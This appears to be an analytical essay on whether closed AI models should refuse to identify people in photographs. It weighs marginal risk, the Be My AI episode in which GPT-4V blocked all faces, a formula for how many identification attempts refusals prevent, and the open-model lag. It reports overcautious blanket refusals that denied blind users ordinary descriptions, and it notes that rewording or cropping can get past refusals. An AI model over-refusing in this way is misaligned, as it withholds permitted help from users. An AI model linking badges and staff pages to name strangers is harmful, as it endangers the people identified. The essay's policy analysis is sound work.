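Laws and licences are rarely enforced against a person running a model at home, but the provider of a closed model can still refuse requests from all its users to identify people. Those refusals probably stop many casual attempts to identify strangers but few determined ones. How much harm they prevent depends mostly on how often people who are refused succeed with another tool, and on how often the model could have identified the person if it had not refused.

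### What counts as added risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose judging open models by their marginal risk, the risk they add beyond what existing tools already make possible. They adapted their six steps from threat modelling, which computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. Applied to identifying a stranger from a photo, the steps look like this:

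1. Threat identification. The analyst names the misuse, the people likely to attempt it and their resources. A man who wants to find a woman he met once has a phone and an evening. A government looking for protesters has a budget and a database of identity photographs, so a chatbot's refusal hardly affects it.
2. Existing risk. Face search sites already let the public trace many strangers whose pictures are online.
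3. Existing defences. Some search sites accept requests to be left out, and stalking and biometric laws deter some people. The best protection is often that a person has few named pictures online.
4. Evidence of marginal risk. Open vision-language models add little to comparing faces and more to reading badges and linking records.
5. Ease of defending against the new risk. A clinic can take its staff portraits offline and a nurse can cover her badge, but neither can recall pictures that a search site has already copied.
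6. Uncertainty and assumptions. The answers above assume that face search stays available to the public and that open models stay poor at comparing faces.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of other kinds of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six could still be correct, but on their own they didn't show that open models increased the risk.

They also assessed the marginal risk in two cases themselves. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could fine-tune an open image generator on a particular person, and after that even people with no skill could produce the images.

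Identifying strangers is more like making fake sexual images than exploiting software flaws, since the offender is often an individual with one victim in mind. But the marginal risk is probably lower than for fake images, because open image generators improved on older image tools, whereas open vision-language models are worse at comparing faces than older face-matching tools. Defence may be harder, because platforms can take down a fake image when somebody posts it, but have nothing to take down when a man privately learns a nurse's name.

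The added risk from an open model also depends on what it is compared with. An open model that answers "who is this?" adds little risk given that PimEyes already exists, but it adds more compared with a closed model that refuses, provided the refusals work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safer without checking how good their safeguards are.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework offers no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks. The same limitation applies to refusals, which also have drawbacks.

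### What blind users lost and got back

The best-documented drawbacks of refusals affect blind people. In March 2023, OpenAI and Be My Eyes, an organisation that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, began testing Be My AI, an app that used GPT-4V to describe photographs. According to OpenAI, the test group grew from nearly 200 people to 16,000 by September and requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

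Testers repeatedly asked for the app to describe the faces and visible features of people they met, people in social media posts and themselves. Sighted people get this information by looking around or in a mirror. OpenAI mentioned "many impassioned comments" but didn't count them. One tester said how much it had meant to get descriptions of family members, including some who had died.

During the test, the app stopped providing these descriptions. ID Tech Wire's *OpenAI Restricts GPT-4's Facial Recognition Capabilities* reported in July 2023 that Jonathan Mosen, a blind tester who had called the tool "extraordinary", found that it now gave him no information about people's faces. David Redmond, another blind user, wrote that the app had begun to block every image containing a face. He thought the privacy concerns were reasonable, since the app had once given him somebody's name without being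 asked.

In *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces*, Be My Eyes told users that it was trying to respect privacy law while representing their wish to know as much as possible about the world, "Including faces." As a compromise, OpenAI then decided to design the product to describe people without naming them, and it hoped to find a way "someday" to let blind users identify people.

Be My AI can once again describe pictures containing faces, but it can't identify the people or give detailed information about them, according to Be My Eyes' current help page, *Using Be My AI*. The app still blurs faces in Illinois. Be My Eyes believes its descriptions comply with the state's biometric privacy law but doesn't want to risk a lawsuit, so blind people there can't use the app to learn whether someone in a picture is smiling.

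This history is stronger evidence about describing people than about naming them. OpenAI reported that testers mostly wanted to know what people look like, which a model can tell them without identifying anyone. Much of the harm in 2023 came from blocking faces altogether. Refusing only to identify people harms blind users less, but it still withholds something sighted people take for granted, such as noticing that a colleague has walked into the room.

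Other help has improved since. The app's users can call a sighted volunteer from within a conversation. In *AI glasses empower people who are blind or low-vision*, Meta advertises glasses that describe surroundings, read text aloud and connect the wearer to Be My Eyes volunteers. Steve Kelley, writing for the American Foundation for the Blind, pointed out that Meta designed the glasses for social media users and that some features happen to suit people with vision loss. None of this replaces being able to recognise an acquaintance. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), a study of visually impaired people who use Be My AI, found that they made up for the app's gaps using memory, hearing, their own judgement and human helpers, but still listed "more accurate identity recognition" among the improvements to work on.

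A wrong name is also worse for someone who can't check it. ID Tech Wire reported that GPT-4 misidentified a famous technology executive and told Mosen about nonexistent buttons on a remote control. A sighted user can look up a picture of the named person and see the mistake, but a blind user might greet a stranger as a friend. Users lose less when a model withholds an unreliable answer than when it withholds a reliable one.

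### The case that refusals achieve little

Refusals probably do less harm to people who want to identify a public figure than to blind users, but there are probably many such people. A reader may want to know which minister is standing behind the president, or whether a viral photograph shows the politician named in the caption. A blanket refusal blocks both questions, though neither threatens anyone's privacy very much.

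Someone determined to find a stranger can pay for a face search service, which is better suited to the task than a chatbot. If refusals mostly stop people with harmless questions, while people who intend harm can still use a better tool, then refusals do more harm than good.

The history of face search supports this view. Understanding AI recounts that Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, said in 2011 that his company had built face recognition technology and withheld it. Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook also experimented with the technology, and none of them released a search engine for faces, but Clearview AI then built one. Understanding AI concluded that voluntary restraint by large companies isn't a sustainable solution and that the United States needs a federal law.

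But Google's restraint did delay the spread of face search. Clearview's founder started work about six years after Schmidt's remark, and the public learned of the company only in 2020. If Google had released a face search engine in 2011, it would have reached far more people far sooner. Even now, the public alternative, PimEyes, is a paid site that many people have never heard of.

The argument that other tools are available also weakens the complaint about refusals to identify public figures. If a stalker can easily use another tool, so can a sighted reader who wants to know a minister's name, and an ordinary image search will often find the original photograph with its caption. Blind users have a stronger complaint, because uploading a picture to another site is little help when they want to know who has just said hello.

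### The case that refusals stop casual misuse

Understanding AI gives the example of a woman who declines to give a man in a bar her phone number. Without face recognition, he has no way to track her down. If he can photograph her and get her name from an app, he could turn up at her home or workplace the next day.

If a chatbot refuses to identify a woman in a photo, the man asking has to know that face search sites exist, find one, probably pay for it and upload her picture. None of this is difficult, but it takes more effort than asking a chatbot that is already on his phone and that he may use for everything else. If he is acting on impulse, he may not bother. Even a refusal he could get around helps the woman if he gives up.

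This argument is stronger for models that can search the web. Such a model could read the name of a clinic on a nurse's tunic, find the staff page and compare the portraits, all in response to one question. A person with an open model can build something similar, but has to connect the tools and check that they work. A provider whose model refuses these requests therefore blocks the most convenient way to identify someone.

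However, closed models don't refuse consistently enough to do this. In the MultiPriv tests, most of them answered nearly all questions that connected a text with a picture of a person, and those are the questions a model with web search would handle best. If a model refuses to identify someone from their face but will still do it from their tunic and a staff page, much of the convenience remains.

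Closed providers can also record attempts. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its automated filters fed into "monitoring and enforcement pipelines", which let it act against users after the fact. Kapoor and colleagues list the lack of such monitoring as one of the features that distinguish open models, though companies that host open models could still monitor some use.

A provider can keep a record without refusing, so this benefit comes from running the model on its own computers rather than from the refusal. The record may also be hard to use, because the man from the bar types the same three words as someone looking at an old school photograph. Kapoor and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in telling legitimate searches for software flaws from malicious ones. Be My AI deletes conversations after 30 days unless the user saves them, which protects the user's privacy but could leave no record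 for a stalking investigation that begins two months later.

### A simple model of substitution

A formula can show what the two sides disagree about. Let a be the share of attempts that people first make on a closed model, r the share of those that the model refuses, and s the share of refused users who then succeed with another tool. The share of attempts that refusals prevent is

a × r × (1 − s).

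If people make 1,000 attempts to identify a stranger, with a = 0.9, r = 0.98 and s = 0.2, then 900 of the attempts are on a closed model, which refuses 882. About 176 of the refused users succeed elsewhere and 706 don't, so refusals stop about 71% of all attempts from succeeding. The table shows the results for other values.

| First made on a closed model (a) | Refused (r) | Refused users who succeed elsewhere (s) | Attempts prevented |
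|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.2 | 71% |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.2 | 39% |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.9 | 9% |

The values of a and s are invented. One refusal rate is OpenAI's 2023 figure for GPT-4V, and the other is GPT-5's rate in MultiPriv, which didn't test models on real strangers.

People who think refusals are useless assume a higher s than people who think they work. Out of a million attempts a year, refusals would prevent about 706,000 if s were 0.2, and about 88,000 even if s were 0.9.

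The nearest evidence on s in Kapoor and colleagues' review concerns fake sexual images. Developers of closed image generators can block requests for these images, but people have used open generators to produce vast numbers of them. Safeguards on closed models therefore don't stop everyone when a free and capable substitute exists. However, the figures count images, not people who switched after a refusal, so they don't give a value for s.

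The same history suggests that convenience matters a lot. People could make fake sexual images with Photoshop for years, but it took skill. Then somebody built a bot for the messaging app Telegram that did the work automatically, and users generated more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with it. The bot added only ease of use, so its popularity supports the idea that many people in the bar example would give up, although sexual images and identification may attract different people.

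Researchers could measure s for identification directly by recruiting consenting "strangers" with varying amounts of material about them online, then asking other participants to identify them from photographs within an hour. Half of those participants would have a chatbot that refuses, and half would have the same chatbot without the refusal. The difference in correct identifications would show how many the refusal prevents. Paid participants might try harder than casual users, so the study should also record who gives up and when.

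### What the formula leaves out

A refused attempt isn't always a prevented identification. A model without web search can't name the nurse from her face, so refusing the question stops something that would have failed anyway. Let c be the share of refused questions that the model would otherwise have answered correctly. If users whose question fails go elsewhere as often as users who meet a refusal, the share of identifications prevented becomes

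a × r × c × (1 − s).

With the values in the first row of the table and c = 0.05, this falls from 71% to 3.5%. For famous actors, c may be high, but finding out an actor's name does little harm. For private people, c has probably been low, and web search could raise it considerably. Refusals may therefore be more useful for the next generation of closed models than they were for GPT-4V. They also prevent wrong answers, which the formula doesn't count but which can send an angry man to the wrong woman's house.

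An average value of s can also overstate how much harm refusals prevent, because the users who cause the most harm may have a much higher s. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 attempts come from casual users with s = 0.05, and 100 come from determined users with s = 0.9. With a = 0.9 and r = 0.98, refusals would stop about 754 of the casual attempts and only 9 of the determined ones. That is 76% of all attempts, but if nearly all the serious harm comes from the determined users, refusals would prevent only about 9% of that harm.

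The two sides probably disagree mainly about how much refusals help when open-weight models will identify people, and the answer depends on how determined the user is. If a man photographs a stranger in a bar and a closed model refuses to identify her, he might not bother to try a second tool. Refusals give almost no protection to someone with an obsessive stalker, who is likely to keep looking for a model that complies.

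The values can also change in response to refusals. People who learn that chatbots won't name anyone may go straight to a face search site, which lowers a without any refusal. Others may not try at all, and the formula doesn't count them either. r should describe a person's whole series of attempts, not a single question. If a model refused 98% of requests and each try were independent, only 82% of users who asked ten times would be refused every time. Real tries aren't independent, because a model that refuses a picture once will tend to refuse it again. But someone who changes the wording or crops the picture gets a fresh chance.

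### How long open models take to catch up

As open models improve, more refused users can succeed with them, which raises s. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch measures this lag with an index that combines many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

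For example, Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Epoch's uncertainty ranges for the two models overlap heavily, so the lag between any two models is much less certain than the average lag.

Other estimates of the gap are longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public tests understate the gap and that it is almost twice as long on private ones, which would turn four months into nearly eight. It also cautions that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers may reach open models through hosting companies whose versions perform worse. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, puts the gap on Epoch's index at three to seven months since the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. It warns that such comparisons use simple,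 standardised setups instead of the software that models work with in practice.

The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months for hacking skills in October 2026, and about seven months in September on a test that uses 60 photographs of partly built IKEA furniture. The furniture test is closer to contextual identification than most tests because the model has to reason about details in a picture. The best score on it rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a seven-month lag can mean a large difference in what the models can do.

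None of these figures measures face recognition well. A combined score can rise because models get better at mathematics or programming. In the face comparison tests described earlier, newer and larger models weren't reliably better, so it makes little sense to measure a model's lag in months. A model's ability to name people from memory depends on which captioned pictures its developer collected. Outsiders can't easily measure this ability in closed models, because they can't tell which faces a model could identify if it didn't refuse. For comparing two faces, the lag is arguably negative, because specialised face-recognition networks are better at it and can already be downloaded.

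The general lag between open and closed models is more relevant to reading context, searching the web and linking records, because these improve with a model's overall reasoning. If open models stay four to seven months behind, refusals in each new closed model will keep withholding the latest few months of progress from people who would misuse it. This matters little for tasks that open models already do well, such as reading a printed badge, but more for searches that take dozens of steps and that last year's models could not complete.

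The best open model may also be too large to run at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best AI models within a year. Stalkers would face this longer delay only if they wanted to avoid leaving records with any company, since others could rent computers or use a hosting service.

### Letting models name some people

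A model could name public figures and people who have agreed to be identified, and refuse to identify anyone else. This would address most of the complaints about blanket refusals without helping the man in the bar, but someone would have to decide who qualifies.

OpenAI seems to have considered letting GPT-4 identify only public figures. In July 2023, ID Tech Wire reported that the company had restricted the model in this way, though the version it released that September refused to name even famous people. The model mainly recognised people with Wikipedia pages, but having a page is a poor test of whether someone is a public figure. Volunteers decide who gets one, and Wikipedia has pages about crime victims and people known for a single unfortunate event. A local councillor may have no page, although voters have good reason to ask who she is.

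Google let well-known people opt out of recognition, according to ID Tech Wire, and OpenAI was considering something similar. To opt out, a person has to know that the feature exists and ask each company separately. If people had to opt in instead, few of the politicians whom voters most want to hold to account would do so.

Any list also depends on correct recognition, because the model has to identify the person in a picture before it can decide whether to name them. If it mistakes a private person for a celebrity, as CLIP sometimes did even at a strict setting, the list allows it to give the wrong name.

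Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers of closed models make such choices alone, while open models let other people set different limits. A newspaper could adapt an open model to name elected officials, and a school could turn naming off. A stalker could also remove the limits on naming, so an exception written into an open model is only a default that users can change.

For private people, Understanding AI proposed a law that would forbid using face recognition to identify strangers but allow people to identify those they already know. One reader suggested judging an app by who supplies its collection of faces. An app that uses only the user's own collection, such as a private photo library, can recognise only people whose pictures the user already has, while an app with a company-supplied collection can identify strangers. The reader also suggested limiting the number of people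 in a user's collection. This test is easier to apply than a definition of fame, and a regulator could check it by examining the app.

Even so, a user can supply a collection without the consent of the people in it. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, has described a version of face recognition for the company's glasses that would remember people the wearer had met or had told it to remember. In an example reported by Social Media Today, the wearer says "okay, this is David, remember this person," with no mention of David's consent. An abusive former partner also has plenty of pictures of the woman he abused. He already knows her name, but glasses that recognised her could alert him whenever she came into view.

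Meta has considered wider versions too. *For Meta's Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought* (Aboulafia, 2026) describes two options for the feature, one limited to people the wearer is connected to on Meta's platforms and one that includes anyone with a public account. Someone who opens a public Instagram account to show her pottery hasn't agreed to let passers-by learn her name, but the second option would let Meta treat her as if she had.

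Meta never went through with the planned launch at a conference for blind people, but the plan shows how accessibility can be used to argue for a much broader product. MacRumors (2026) reported that the same internal memo described the political climate as favorable because critics would be busy with other concerns. The Next Web reported that Meta didn't respond when WIRED asked whether the company was building the feature for blind users.

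Aboulafia, who leads disability rights and technology work at the Center for Democracy & Technology, calls this use of accessibility a Trojan horse. She notes that some blind people already use other face recognition tools as aids, but argues that identifying everyone with a public account goes much further than they need. Disabled people are also more likely to experience stalking and abuse by a partner, so they would be among those at risk. Blind bystanders can't see the small light that shows the glasses are recording.

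An exception for blind users would require someone to check who is blind, and would still let users identify strangers who hadn't agreed to it. A contact list would avoid both problems. A blind person could ask friends and colleagues for permission, store their pictures on the phone, and hear their names when they enter the room. The app wouldn't name anyone else, so it would be of little use for identifying strangers. To offer this, a provider would have to drop the rule against comparing faces that OpenAI adopted in 2023, at least for pictures the user has stored with permission.
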